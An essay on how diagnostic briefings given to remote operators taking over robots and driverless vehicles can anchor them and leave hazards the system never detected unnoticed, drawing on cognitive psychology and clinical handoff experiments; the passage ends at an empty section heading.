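# How handover briefings can anchor an incoming operator and hide hazards the system never detected

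## What a handover briefing does and how it can mislead

A handover briefing is the information a person receives when they take over a task from a machine or another person. Hospitals depend on these briefings. At the end of a night shift, one doctor tells the next that the man in bed four has chest pain, probably from acid reflux, and the day doctor starts from that assessment. Software now generates similar briefings for people who take over robots and driverless vehicles. The incoming operator is the person who receives the briefing and takes control, such as the day doctor or a control room worker who puts on a headset to see through a robot's cameras.

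A briefing often explains what went wrong. The explanation can be false, and the operator may act on it. Even a true explanation can do harm, because if it seems satisfying, the operator may stop looking when the scene still contains a hazard that no sensor detected. These two harms are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not prevent the other.

### How a person comes to take over

In a remote takeover, a person at a distance takes control of a robot or vehicle, or makes decisions for it, after its autonomy has failed or stopped. For example, the Tokyo start-up Telexistence has since 2022 put shelf-stocking robots in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores, and staff in Manila monitor the robots. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and recovers it with joysticks, according to a Rest of World article quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience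 stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. Slashdot, which summarised the article under the same headline, reported that about 60 workers step in about 4% of the time. Planned sessions are not remote takeovers. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes how owners of the home robot NEO can schedule hours in which a remote operator does the harder chores, but in those sessions there is no failure to diagnose.

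Small problems can stop robots. Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, remarks in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that a machine capable of acrobatics may still struggle to pick up a Coke can. For vehicles, Nick, Käppler and Deml's *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* mentions problems such as roadworks that shift the lanes, signs defaced with stickers, bad weather, and obstacles on roads with a solid line.

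On public roads, remote staff usually advise while the vehicle's software keeps driving. Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven companies about their operations. Aurora (2026) replied that its specialists cannot drive its trucks remotely, while Tesla, in the same collection of letters, described brief direct control at no more than 10 mph as a last resort. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office. No federal standard governs the work.

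The incoming operator starts out knowing very little about the scene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43, and those agents answer requests without watching any car continuously. An agent who has just finished with another car in another city doesn't know, as a driver in the seat would, that a child on a scooter disappeared behind the van ten seconds ago.

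The operator's view is also narrow. The laboratory workstation that Nick and colleagues built gives a fair idea of what an operator might face. It has three stacked screens. The top screen shows the road ahead, with the side mirrors in the lower corners. The middle screen shows a problem notification above the connection status, a satellite map and vehicle data. The bottom screen shows a drawing of the road from above, with the obstacle as a blue rectangle. In a working system, the vehicle's own detections would presumably supply that drawing, so an object the vehicle failed to detect would not appear in it. Nick and colleagues also mention a simpler tablet prototype that shows only the most critical vehicle data, with little of the surroundings, and offers ready-made manoeuvres to choose from.

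Operators also work under time pressure. Waymo told Markey, in a letter published alongside Aurora's, that an exchange with a car typically lasts seconds, and that it measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Motional, another of the seven companies, tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. A stopped machine may also be blocking a lane or an aisle, which is itself dangerous.

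A briefing makes up for part of this. A robot may have force readings from its fingers and a log of the last few minutes. The operator has neither, but a line of text can give her the gist in two seconds. According to the same collection of letters, Motional's cars stop and send the agent some context and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Most failures also have ordinary causes. If water causes nine in ten slips, an operator who checks for water first will usually be right, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to begin each of fifty calls a shift by doubting everything. A good briefing can also warn her of dangers the sensors detected, such as a forklift approaching from the left, and she could use the time it saves to look at the rest of the room. I think this is a strong case for briefings, and anyone who proposes to delay or withhold them has to answer it.

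### One failed lift in two versions

The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In a similar, hypothetical setting, a humanoid robot reaches for a box on a stockroom shelf, fails to lift it, stops and requests help. An operator in another city accepts the request. Her screen shows the robot's hands and the front of the box, as seen from its head camera. A line of text above the picture reads, "Grip slipped; box surface probably wet."

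The wet surface is the named cause, which is the briefing's explanation for the failure. The medical equivalent is the working diagnosis, such as reflux for the man in bed four. Suppose the robot cannot measure wetness. Its hands closed, pulled upward and slid, and software matched that pattern to the most common explanation.

In version A, the cause given in the briefing is wrong. The box is dry, and a strap holds it to the shelf. When the robot's hands pull on a box that can't move, they can slide much as they do on a wet one, so the readings fit both explanations. An operator who accepts the briefing will set a firmer grip and pull again, and the robot may tear the box or bring down the shelf.

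In version B, the named cause is right. The box is wet and the grip slipped. But a container above is leaking, and a worker is crouching behind the robot, outside the default camera view. The operator sets a firmer grip, which holds. Once the box comes free, the robot steps back to turn and collides with the worker.

The leak and the worker are both undetected hazards, meaning dangers in the scene that the system did not sense or recognise and so cannot report. The leak may well appear in the camera picture as a dark streak that no software recognises as a leak. The worker does not appear in any picture that someone is looking at.

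### Names for the errors

An operator who has read the briefing can anchor on it, which means giving too much weight to that early information and adjusting too little to what comes later. In version A, an operator who has just read "wet" might notice the end of the strap and mistake it for loose packaging.

Diagnostic momentum is the tendency for people to become more confident in a diagnosis as it passes from person to person, without new evidence. The operator ends her shift with the note "wet box, could not lift". Her successor tells the store manager that the stock is damp, and the manager orders a dehumidifier. The diagnosis is no longer qualified with "probably", although nobody has touched the box.

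Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses what the machine did not flag, as when the operator in version B assumes that nobody is near because no warning about people has appeared. It also produces commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when the operator in version A approves a suggested retry with the strap in plain view. A proposed plan carries this risk even without an explanation, because "retry with firmer grip" makes sense only if the grip was the problem.

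Attentional tunnelling, or tunnel vision, is focusing on one place or idea for so long that one misses important events elsewhere. The operator zooms in on the robot's fingertips for half a minute to judge the grip and misses the liquid running down the shelf at the edge of the same picture.

These labels overlap, and several could apply to one bad takeover. They also don't match the two versions exactly, since an anchored operator may also stop searching. Clinical teaching nevertheless makes a similar distinction. The University of Pittsburgh's *Selected Biases*, a short list of errors in diagnosis, places anchoring and diagnostic momentum under premature closure, the failure to consider other diagnoses adequately, which is the problem in version A. Version B better fits the entry for search satisficing, in which a "eureka" diagnosis leads the clinician to neglect other evidence. For example,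 a doctor correctly identifies the fracture that explains the pain but overlooks a second fracture on the same X-ray.

### Why a more accurate diagnosis removes only one of the harms

Suppose engineers improve the software until the causes it names are never wrong. The problem in version A disappears, because the message now reads "box strapped to shelf" and the operator releases the strap. Nothing changes in version B, because the briefing was already correct.

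A diagnosis explains why the lift failed, but before the operator moves the robot, she also needs to know what will happen if it moves. The worker crouching behind the robot had no part in the failure, so tracing the causes of the slipping hands would not reveal the worker's presence, however far back the diagnosis went. The leak is a partial exception because it made the box wet, and a diagnosis that went one step further back could have found it.

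Suppose that in 1,000 takeovers the briefing names the wrong cause 100 times, and that 20 times there is an undetected hazard the operator would find by looking round. If operators look round half the time, they miss 10 of the 20 hazards. Perfect diagnosis would eliminate the 100 wrong causes, but operators would still miss 10 hazards if they looked round as often as before. If long experience of correct briefings led them to look round only a quarter of the time, they would miss 15. If they instead used the time saved to look round in three cases out of four, they would miss 5. Better diagnosis could therefore make accidents from undetected hazards rarer or more common, depending on how operators respond, and only observing operators can show which.

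The versions also differ in what happens after the operator acts. In version A, the firmer grip does not free the box, and this second failure gives the operator some reason to doubt the briefing, though the first pull may already have done the damage. In version B, the remedy lifts the box, which seems to confirm the briefing, and nothing prompts the operator to look again before the robot steps back.

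A rear camera with software for detecting people would have saved the worker, whatever the briefing said about the grip. But that improvement in sensing only addresses one hazard the system had failed to detect, and the system might still miss the next unfamiliar object.

Vehicle companies have another safeguard. All seven told Markey that their driving software would ignore dangerous advice from a remote person, but his office doubts this after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus on incorrect information from a remote agent. Even when such a check works, it can use only what the vehicle has sensed and recognised. It may stop a car from following a suggested path into a cyclist its sensors have detected. If the system never registered the hazard, the check cannot respond to it, and a person has to spot it by looking.

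An independent scene scan is the incoming operator's own look over the whole scene, without guidance from the briefing. In the stockroom, she would turn the cameras left, right, up and behind before touching the grip controls, regardless of the message above the picture. The scan would probably show her the strap in version A, and in version B the leak and the worker, if one of the robot's cameras can reach them. It adds some seconds to every call, including the great majority in which there is nothing to find.

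## Why a named cause narrows the search: theory and basic psychology

If a briefing leads an operator to skip the scan of the stockroom, or to look round and still miss the strap, the reason is probably how people treat an early explanation. Psychologists have described several ways this can happen. The founding experiments used a wheel of fortune, a number puzzle, chess positions, a diagram of car faults and chest X-rays, not robots, so each result has to be adapted before it applies to a remote takeover.

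### Starting from the first answer

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. An experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them, and they said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65, even though the starting numbers were arbitrary. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

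Another of their demonstrations is closer to a takeover, because participants were in a hurry and supplied their own starting point. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. An operator who forms a first idea from a glance at the robot's hands could also adjust too little from it, even without a briefing, so withholding the named cause would not eliminate anchoring.

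These were numerical estimates, but a cause is not a number, so an operator can't adjust halfway from a wet box to a strapped one. "Probably wet" could plausibly anchor a quantity behind the decision, such as how likely the operator thinks water is or how much extra grip force she sets.

Anchoring also bears on hazards that the briefing leaves out. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Bar-Hillel in which people preferred a simple 50% chance of winning to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, with replacement, from a bag in which 10% of the marbles were red. The second bet was slightly better, at 52%. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this preference to people starting from the 10% and adjusting upward too little, which they say also leads people to underestimate how often a system with many parts will fail. Similarly, if each of twelve places in a stockroom has an independent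 1% chance of containing something dangerous, the chance that at least one of them does is about 11%. An operator who starts from the 1% and adjusts too little will think the room is safer than it is.

### Checking the cause where it ought to hold

A careful operator will check the briefing before acting on it, but people tend to examine cases in which their idea predicts success and seldom examine cases in which it predicts failure. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this the positive test strategy.

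The standard demonstration is a puzzle that the psychologist Wason published in 1960. The experimenter tells a player that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and the player proposes other triples to work out the rule. A typical player guesses "increasing by two" and proposes 6, 8, 10. The experimenter says yes, and will say yes to every triple that fits the guess, because the real rule is only that the numbers increase. To discover the mistake, the player has to propose a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 2, 4, 7.

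The leak in version B could stay hidden in the same way. The operator believes that this box is wet, and each further look at the box confirms it. But everything below the leaking container is wet, including the floor where the robot is about to step. She would learn that her belief is too narrow only by checking something she expects to be dry.

The problem in version A is that the evidence fits both explanations. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Many chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party, a question that introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. An operator who replays the force readings to see whether the hands slid learns about as little, because hands also slide on a strapped box.

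Klayman and Ha mostly defended the strategy, though, and their argument is good. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 boxes are too slippery to lift, and that an operator's rule of thumb also picks out 100 boxes, 80 of them slippery. If she checks the boxes that the rule picks out, 20 in 100 will prove it wrong. If she checks the others, she will find 20 slippery boxes among 900, or about 2%. Positive tests therefore expose errors nine times as often. More generally, if a share *p* of boxes is slippery and the rule picks out the same share, the first error rate is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the second. That ratio is greater than 1 whenever *p* is below one half, as it is for most things that people want to explain.

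The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Klayman and Ha give the example of a serious infectious disease, where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, so doctors should re-examine people who tested negative. The space behind the robot is similar, because nothing points to a problem there, but missing one would be very harmful.

People test more widely when they have plenty of chances and nobody is pressing them for a quick answer. An incoming agent whose employer measures handling time does not work under those conditions. Wason's puzzle also became much easier when the experimenter called each triple either "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Players treated these as two rules and looked for examples of both. They made even fewer negative tests than usual, so they did better because they had a second named possibility to look for, not because they had become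 more sceptical.

### A first idea that holds the eyes

People may not know where they are looking. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of expert chess players. After finding one solution to a problem, the players reported that they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the features that mattered for the first. Psychologists call this fixation on a familiar solution the Einstellung effect, or set effect.

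*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes an experiment using a chess position with two solutions, a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Half of the International Masters found the shorter solution, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, even though Candidate Masters rank about three standard deviations above the average player. When one piece was moved so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, every player in these groups found the shorter solution. When the familiar checkmate was available, the experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who had never been distracted by it.

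The familiar solution continued to slow players for a time after it was removed. Those who had struggled with the first version took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, while comparable players who had not seen the first version took 37. If something similar happens in version A, an operator whose second pull fails may still take longer to find the strap than a colleague who never read the word "wet".

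*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) established an important limit to this effect. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. So a first idea seems to hold people most firmly when it is good enough to work. This makes version B the more worrying case for a takeover, because its remedy works.

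The effect seen in chess players could be weaker or stronger in a stockroom operator. It could be weaker because the players thought of the first solution themselves, and an operator may hold less tightly to an idea that came from software. It could be stronger because the players could see the whole board and the experimenters had asked them for a second solution, while the operator sees only part of the scene and nobody has asked her to look for a second problem. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism causes many other biases, though they present this as a hypothesis for future work.

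### Causes missing from the list

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to group the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied trees for a car that fails to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus a last branch for all other problems. People imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

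Other people saw a fault tree with several branches removed. The faults on those branches still happen to cars, so anyone who noticed the gap should have moved those cases to "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues found that people largely failed to do this. The failure occurred among students and also among experienced garage mechanics, who had presumably seen plenty of cars with the missing faults.

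A briefing that gives one cause is like a fault tree with a single branch, where only the word "probably" allows for other problems. If people treat briefings as they treated the fault trees, an operator will give too little weight to straps, hooks, neighbouring boxes and anything else that might stop a lift. Changing "probably wet" to "wet or other cause" might not help much, because people underused the full tree's catch-all branch even though it was on the page.

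The right remedy depends on why the effect occurs. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which faults belong under which branch (ambiguity), or may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). An operator who cannot think of straps needs a reminder that they exist. But if she trusts the list to be complete, she is reasoning sensibly from a false premise and needs to know how the software arrived at its list.

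### Stopping after the first finding

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that they sometimes miss a second fracture after finding the first. They called this error "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a reader who has found something that explains the case feels satisfied and stops. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum and colleagues tested for this effect in the laboratory. They measured how well readers detected real lesions on X-ray images, then added a simulated nodule elsewhere on the same images and measured again. Since the original lesions were identical both times, any drop in detecting them had to come from the presence of the nodule.

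It is much less clear whether readers stop early. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence. Researchers replaced the first term in its title with the second because "satisfaction" implied an explanation that nobody had established. In an early test, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. A later study did find shorter searches, but it set a 30-second limit, and readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. Those readers had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

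Besides satisfaction, there are two other explanations for why people miss a second target. The first is that finding one target prepares a person to see similar things, so they miss dissimilar ones. The second is that the first target uses up attention and working memory. In laboratory searches, people found the second target more often if the experimenters removed the first from the display after it was found. Adamo and colleagues conclude that each theory has some support but none explains all the errors. Stopping early seems to contribute, since people who searched for less time after finding the first target missed more, and people who expected a second target searched for longer.

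In the stockroom, an operator could miss the worker because she never turns the camera that way, and miss the leak because she is thinking about grip force, even while looking straight at it. A prompt to look around would help her notice the worker but might not help her notice the leak.

The effect also varies a lot in trained readers. Adamo and colleagues note that a common way of calculating it in laboratory studies exaggerated it. People usually find the easier target first, so the "second" targets were harder than average to begin with. Corrected methods made the effect smaller but did not eliminate it. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015) repeated the nodule experiment with 20 radiologists and 64 computed radiographs. According to Adamo and colleagues, readers in the newer studies tended to report fewer real abnormalities and also fewer false ones when the nodule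 was present. That looks more like reluctance to report anything further than a reduced ability to see. *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures* (2012), which tested 24 readers on 70 simulated accident victims, concluded that a severe injury may not cause readers to miss a subtle fracture at all.

### The stockroom as a serial search

A simple model of visual search can be used to estimate roughly what is lost by stopping once the target is found. Warden (2024) describes it in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* as background to her experiments with highlighted targets. In the model, a person inspects objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. Average search time is *a* + *tN*/2, where *a* is the time to make and confirm a response, *t* is the time to inspect one object and reject it, and *N* is the number of objects that are not the target. *N* is halved because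 the person finds the target, on average, halfway through. If a cue always marks the right object, the time is *a* + *t*.

Suppose the cause of the failed lift is visible in one place in the stockroom, there are 12 other places to look, *a* is 1 second and *t* is 2 seconds. The unaided search takes 1 + 2 × 12/2 = 13 seconds on average. With a correct briefing, it takes 3 seconds.

Suppose the crouching worker is at one of the other 12 places. If the unaided operator checks places in random order until she finds the cause, she has a 50% chance of reaching the worker first. The operator with the briefing goes directly to the wet box and stops, so she never reaches the worker.

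This assumes that the briefing is correct, the operator recognises whatever she looks at, the worker stays still, every place takes equally long to inspect, and nothing in her peripheral vision draws her attention. It also assumes that she searches in random order, which is the most doubtful assumption. A real operator without a briefing would probably start at the robot's hands, where the trouble is, and find the water early, so her chance of coming across the worker would be well below one half. Warden notes that the model also leaves out how closely targets resemble other objects and how complex the task is, but considers it a reasonable approximation.

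The harm in this example comes entirely from stopping the search early. The unaided search takes 15 seconds once we include the 2 seconds spent inspecting the cause itself, which the unaided formula leaves out, so the briefing saves 12 seconds. A briefed operator who used those 12 seconds to check six of the other 12 places would find the worker half the time, as often as her unaided colleague and in the same time. If she checked all 12, she would always find the worker, and the call would take 27 seconds.

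By the same arithmetic, if the briefing in version A sends her to the wrong place, and she sees that the cause isn't there and searches the rest at random, she takes on average only one second longer than she would with no briefing. In this model, a wrong cause is almost harmless to someone who recognises that it is wrong, so the danger in version A must come from accepting it. Anchoring, uninformative checks and a fixed gaze could each lead an operator to do that.

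### When relying on the briefing is sound

It does not follow that operators should distrust briefings. The number on the wheel of fortune carried no information, so any influence it had was an error. A briefing that is right nine times in ten does carry information. An operator who follows it will still be wrong one time in ten, and those mistakes alone are no proof of bias. To show bias, an experimenter has to show that she gave the briefing more weight than its record justified, for example by continuing to believe in water after seeing the strap. (How reliable a briefing must be to do more good than harm is a separate calculation, which depends on the cost of each kind of error.)

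Tversky and Kahneman say that mental shortcuts in general are "highly economical and usually effective" but lead to predictable errors. Bilalić and colleagues likewise regard their chess players' fixation as a side effect of a mechanism that normally lets people respond quickly to familiar situations.

The most important mistake in version B concerns what the operator stops worrying about once she confirms that the box is wet. Her confirmation gives her good reason to drop some worries but not others. Suppose the robot's hands slid in 1,000 stops, each with only one cause. In 700 the box was wet, in 200 a strap held it, and in 100 there was some other cause. A worker is behind the robot in 20 of the 1,000, and is equally likely to be there whatever caused the stop. A container is leaking overhead in 50, and in all 50 the leak has wetted the box.

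| | All 1,000 stops | The 700 stops with a confirmed wet box |
|---|---|---|
| A strap holds the box | 200 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| A worker is behind the robot | 20 (2%) | 14 (2%) |
| A container is leaking overhead | 50 (5%) | 50 (7%) |

Seeing the water rules out the strap, because the strap was a rival explanation of the same event. In a real stockroom a box can be both wet and strapped, so the probability of a strap would fall to a small number rather than to zero. An operator who stops looking for straps at this point is reasoning well.

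The water does not change the probability that a worker is present, which is still 2% after she confirms the cause, because workers were equally common in stops with and without wet boxes. If she now feels that the situation is under control and that the robot can safely step back, she is wrongly extending her justified reassurance about the strap to the worker.

A leak becomes more likely, since leaks can make boxes wet. Confirming the cause should make her look at the shelf above. It might even be a reason to look behind the robot, if the worker is crouching there to mop the floor.

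Whether a 2% risk justifies a look then depends on how the time spent looking compares with the harm it could prevent. Checking the other 12 places takes 24 seconds, so operators would spend 20 minutes looking for each worker they found. That seems worthwhile if the robot could cause a serious injury, and too long if it is small and slow. An operator who weighs this and decides not to look may have misjudged the time or the harm, but she is not anchored. However, the 2% is invented, and a company that has never counted undetected hazards has no better figure to give her.

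### How large the effect would be in trained operators

Theory gives reasonable grounds for predicting the direction of some effects. Naming the wrong cause should slow the search for the right one, even after the first remedy has failed. Operators should miss more unrelated hazards when the named cause is correct and the remedy works than when the remedy fails. Time pressure should make both problems worse. Naming two possible causes should lead operators to look for signs of both.

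The founding experiments are poor guides to the size of these effects because researchers designed many of them to bring out the error. Wason chose his rule so that positive tests would mislead. The chess position contained a tempting inferior solution, so the fall of three standard deviations applies to positions of that kind. It is not known how many real takeovers contain a comparable trap.

Training does not reliably prevent this narrowing of the search. Half of the International Masters avoided fixating on the familiar checkmate, which suggests that a high level of skill offers some protection. But experienced mechanics were poor at noticing missing faults in their own trade, and radiologists showed the effect in some studies but not others.

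The theories make different predictions about whether extra time would help an operator. If operators miss hazards because they stop searching early, they could use the ten or so seconds that a briefing saves to keep looking. But if they miss hazards because the first problem occupies their attention, they could spend those seconds looking at the leak they already know about. Telling the two explanations apart would take an experiment with working operators and planted hazards. Some operators would get a correct cause, some a wrong one and some none, and an eye tracker would record whether those who missed a hazard had ever looked at it.

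## Experiments on clinical handoffs that name a diagnosis

Medical researchers have run part of that experiment, using a patient simulator instead of a stockroom. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) gave some medical students a correct diagnosis, some a wrong one and some none, then counted how many recognised a heart attack. The trial didn't include a second, unrelated illness, so it bears on version A of the failed lift, where the named cause is wrong, but not on version B. Other experiments on clinical handoffs have the same limit.

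### A heart attack announced as a lung clot

The 156 students were in their fourth year at the University of Basel. Each played a resident (a doctor in specialist training) on call in an emergency department, with a few minutes to assess a new patient. The patient was a mannequin with a pulse and a moving chest, voiced by an experienced physician through a loudspeaker. The patient told every student that he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and shortness of breath, and that the doctor had sent him to hospital. One group of 52 also heard that the doctor considered it an emergency, but heard no diagnosis. A second group heard that the doctor had judged it to be a heart attack, and a third that he had judged it a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

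The patient was having a heart attack in all three versions and gave the same scripted answers. If a student asked, the pain was pressing and constricting, it spread to his left elbow and neck, and he had smoked a packet a day for 30 years. Breathing did not make the pain worse, his legs were not swollen and he had not travelled recently. Students who heard the wrong diagnosis got five minutes instead of four so they would have time to test it.

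| | No diagnosis | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who recognised the heart attack | 48/52 (92%) | 49/52 (94%) | 14/52 (27%) |
| Students' questions per minute (median) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Students who requested a blood test for clots | 0/52 | 3/52 | 22/52 |
| Students who gave aspirin | 9/52 | 13/52 | 1/52 |
| Physicians who recognised the heart attack | 20/21 (95%) | no such group | 15/23 (65%) |

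In the group given the wrong diagnosis, 31 students (60%) concluded that the patient had a pulmonary embolism. Meyer and colleagues counted 14 (27%) as correct, a generous figure because it includes any student who mentioned a heart attack only as one possibility. A table in the same paper lists 21 correct students in this group, which would make the rate 40%, still less than half that of the other groups. Students who suspected a clot looked for clots and mostly withheld the drugs that a heart attack calls for, so they made errors of both commission and omission.

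The 44 physicians were residents and fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty), and most had graduated some years earlier. They did much better than the students, but the wrong diagnosis still lowered their performance by 30 percentage points. Six of the 23 who heard it (26%) adopted it; the paper's abstract mistakenly gives 19%. Meyer and colleagues had planned for about 80 physicians but stopped at a scheduled halfway check because the difference was already large enough. Trials that stop early for that reason tend to overestimate the effect, so the true drop may well be smaller.

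A routine test can correct a wrong diagnosis if clinicians order it whatever they believe. Here, a full electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, would probably have exposed the mistake. Of the 23 physicians with the wrong diagnosis, 21 either recognised the heart attack or ordered the recording. Only 28 of the 52 students did either.

Students who had heard any diagnosis, right or wrong, asked fewer questions per minute than those who had heard none. Students in the wrong-diagnosis group took a minute longer than those with no diagnosis, but both groups asked seven questions in total. The typical student in the wrong-diagnosis group asked only one question specific to a lung clot, and students who avoided the error asked no more of these questions than students who made it. Those who avoided it were more likely to have asked what the pain felt like or whether it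 spread. Knowing from a textbook that heart attack pain presses and spreads did not make a student more likely to ask. Meyer and colleagues conclude that similar people approached the case in similar ways, and that the outcome depended largely on whether the diagnosis they had heard was right and whether they asked a few specific questions.

This is close to what Klayman and Ha's work would predict. Chest pain and breathlessness fit a clot as well as a heart attack, so the opening complaint seemed to confirm whatever the family doctor had said. But the students ran few tests of any kind, rather than the many uninformative ones that work would predict.

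A remote operator in version A is in a similar position. She has little time, must gather the evidence herself, and has heard one confident claim from a source she cannot question. The trial may exaggerate her risk in some respects, because it used a single pair of illnesses that doctors often confuse, and because the family doctor gave a judgement without a "probably". Experiments on computer suggestions can address the separate question of whether people defer more to a doctor or to a line of software text.

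### How often the diagnosis must be right

A wrong diagnosis hurt the students far more than a correct one helped them. But family doctors and good briefings are usually right, so a sensible comparison would weight the harm by how often they are wrong.

Let *N* be the share of people who solve a case with no diagnosis, *C* the share who solve it with a correct one and *W* the share who solve it with a wrong one. If the diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the share who solve the case is *pC* + (1 − *p*)*W*. Naming a diagnosis improves accuracy when that exceeds *N*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even reliability:

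*p*\* = (*N* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*)

In a group of 52 students, a correct diagnosis from the family doctor raised the number who were right from 48 to 49, and a wrong one lowered it to 14. It therefore takes 34 correct diagnoses to offset one wrong one, so the doctor would have to be right at least (48 − 14)/(49 − 14) = 34/35 of the time, or about 97%, to avoid lowering the students' accuracy. A doctor who was right nine times in ten would have lowered it from 92% to about 88%.

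The break-even reliability is so high because the case was easy. Nearly everyone solved it unaided, so a correct diagnosis could hardly improve the results. The gain of one student could be chance, but even if all 52 students given the correct diagnosis had been right, the break-even reliability would still have been 34/38, or 89%. No physicians were given the correct diagnosis, but if such a group had scored perfectly, the break-even reliability would have been 86%, the lowest possible value.

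Harder cases are different, as two invented examples show.

| Case | No diagnosis | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues' students | 92% | 94% | 27% | 97% |
| Moderately hard (invented) | 60% | 90% | 20% | 57% |
| Very hard (invented) | 30% | 90% | 10% | 25% |

In the very hard case, a diagnosis that is wrong three times in four does no net harm, because most people would fail without one. Takeovers probably include all three kinds of case. If the strap is in plain view of the head camera, most operators would find it unaided, so a briefing has to be right almost always to be worth having. If the only sign of the fault is a pattern in the force log, which the operator never sees, even a mediocre guess could help her.

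A company using the formula would have to check its assumptions. The formula assumes that cases are equally hard whether the briefing is right or wrong, but software probably errs most on odd failures that people also find difficult. Suppose that operators without a briefing solve 90% of ordinary stops and 40% of odd ones. A correct briefing on the ordinary stops raises their accuracy to 95%, and a wrong briefing on the odd ones lowers it to 20%. The gain is 5 points and the loss is 20, so the briefing breaks even when it is right 80% of the time. A company that measured unaided accuracy only on ordinary stops would calculate a break-even point of 93% and might reject a useful briefing.

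The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight. An operator with no idea why the lift failed may leave the box alone and call the store, while one who thinks water is the cause pulls harder. Suppose mistakes after a wrong briefing are twice as serious as others. In the very hard case, 100 operators without a briefing make 70 mistakes. With a wrong briefing they make 90, which count as 180, and with a correct one they make 10. The break-even reliability becomes (180 − 70)/(180 − 10), or 65%, instead of 25%. However, students with the correct diagnosis asked five questions instead of seven, and where a stopped robot is blocking an aisle, the time saved could justify a briefing that slightly lowers accuracy.

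The calculation also covers only version A, since it counts mistakes about the cause and not missed hazards.

### Hearing the diagnosis first or last

If an early diagnosis anchors people, one possible remedy is to give it after the facts. A Japanese experiment tested this with 40 interns, doctors in their first years after medical school. Each listened to eight recorded emergency department handoffs, four with a correct working diagnosis and four with a wrong one. Half the interns heard the diagnosis at the start of every recording and half at the end.

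Whether interns heard the diagnosis first or last made no detectable difference to their error rate, which was 39.4% when they heard it first and 38.8% when they heard it last. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points in favour of late disclosure to 10 points against it, so late disclosure could still have a moderate benefit.

Interns made errors in 20.6% of cases when the handoff named the correct diagnosis and 57.5% when it named a wrong one. The researchers attributed 48 of the 92 errors after wrong diagnoses to diagnostic momentum. The other 44 had some other origin, and some of those cases may just have been hard. No group heard the recordings without a diagnosis, so the interns' unaided accuracy is unknown. The break-even reliability, which is how often the named diagnosis must be correct for interns to do as well with it as without it, could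 therefore be almost anything. It would be 47% if they would have solved 60% of the cases alone, and 88% if they would have solved 75%.

The interns could not examine a patient or ask questions. The late group heard the evidence before the diagnosis, but somebody else had selected that evidence, and the interns knew the diagnosis before they had to answer. The nearest equivalent in the stockroom is moving "box surface probably wet" from the top line of the message to the bottom line, with the operator still reading the whole message before she touches the cameras. This evidence gives little reason to expect that change to help much. The recordings could not test what happens when an operator looks around the room before any message appears.

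### Experiments that found little or no effect

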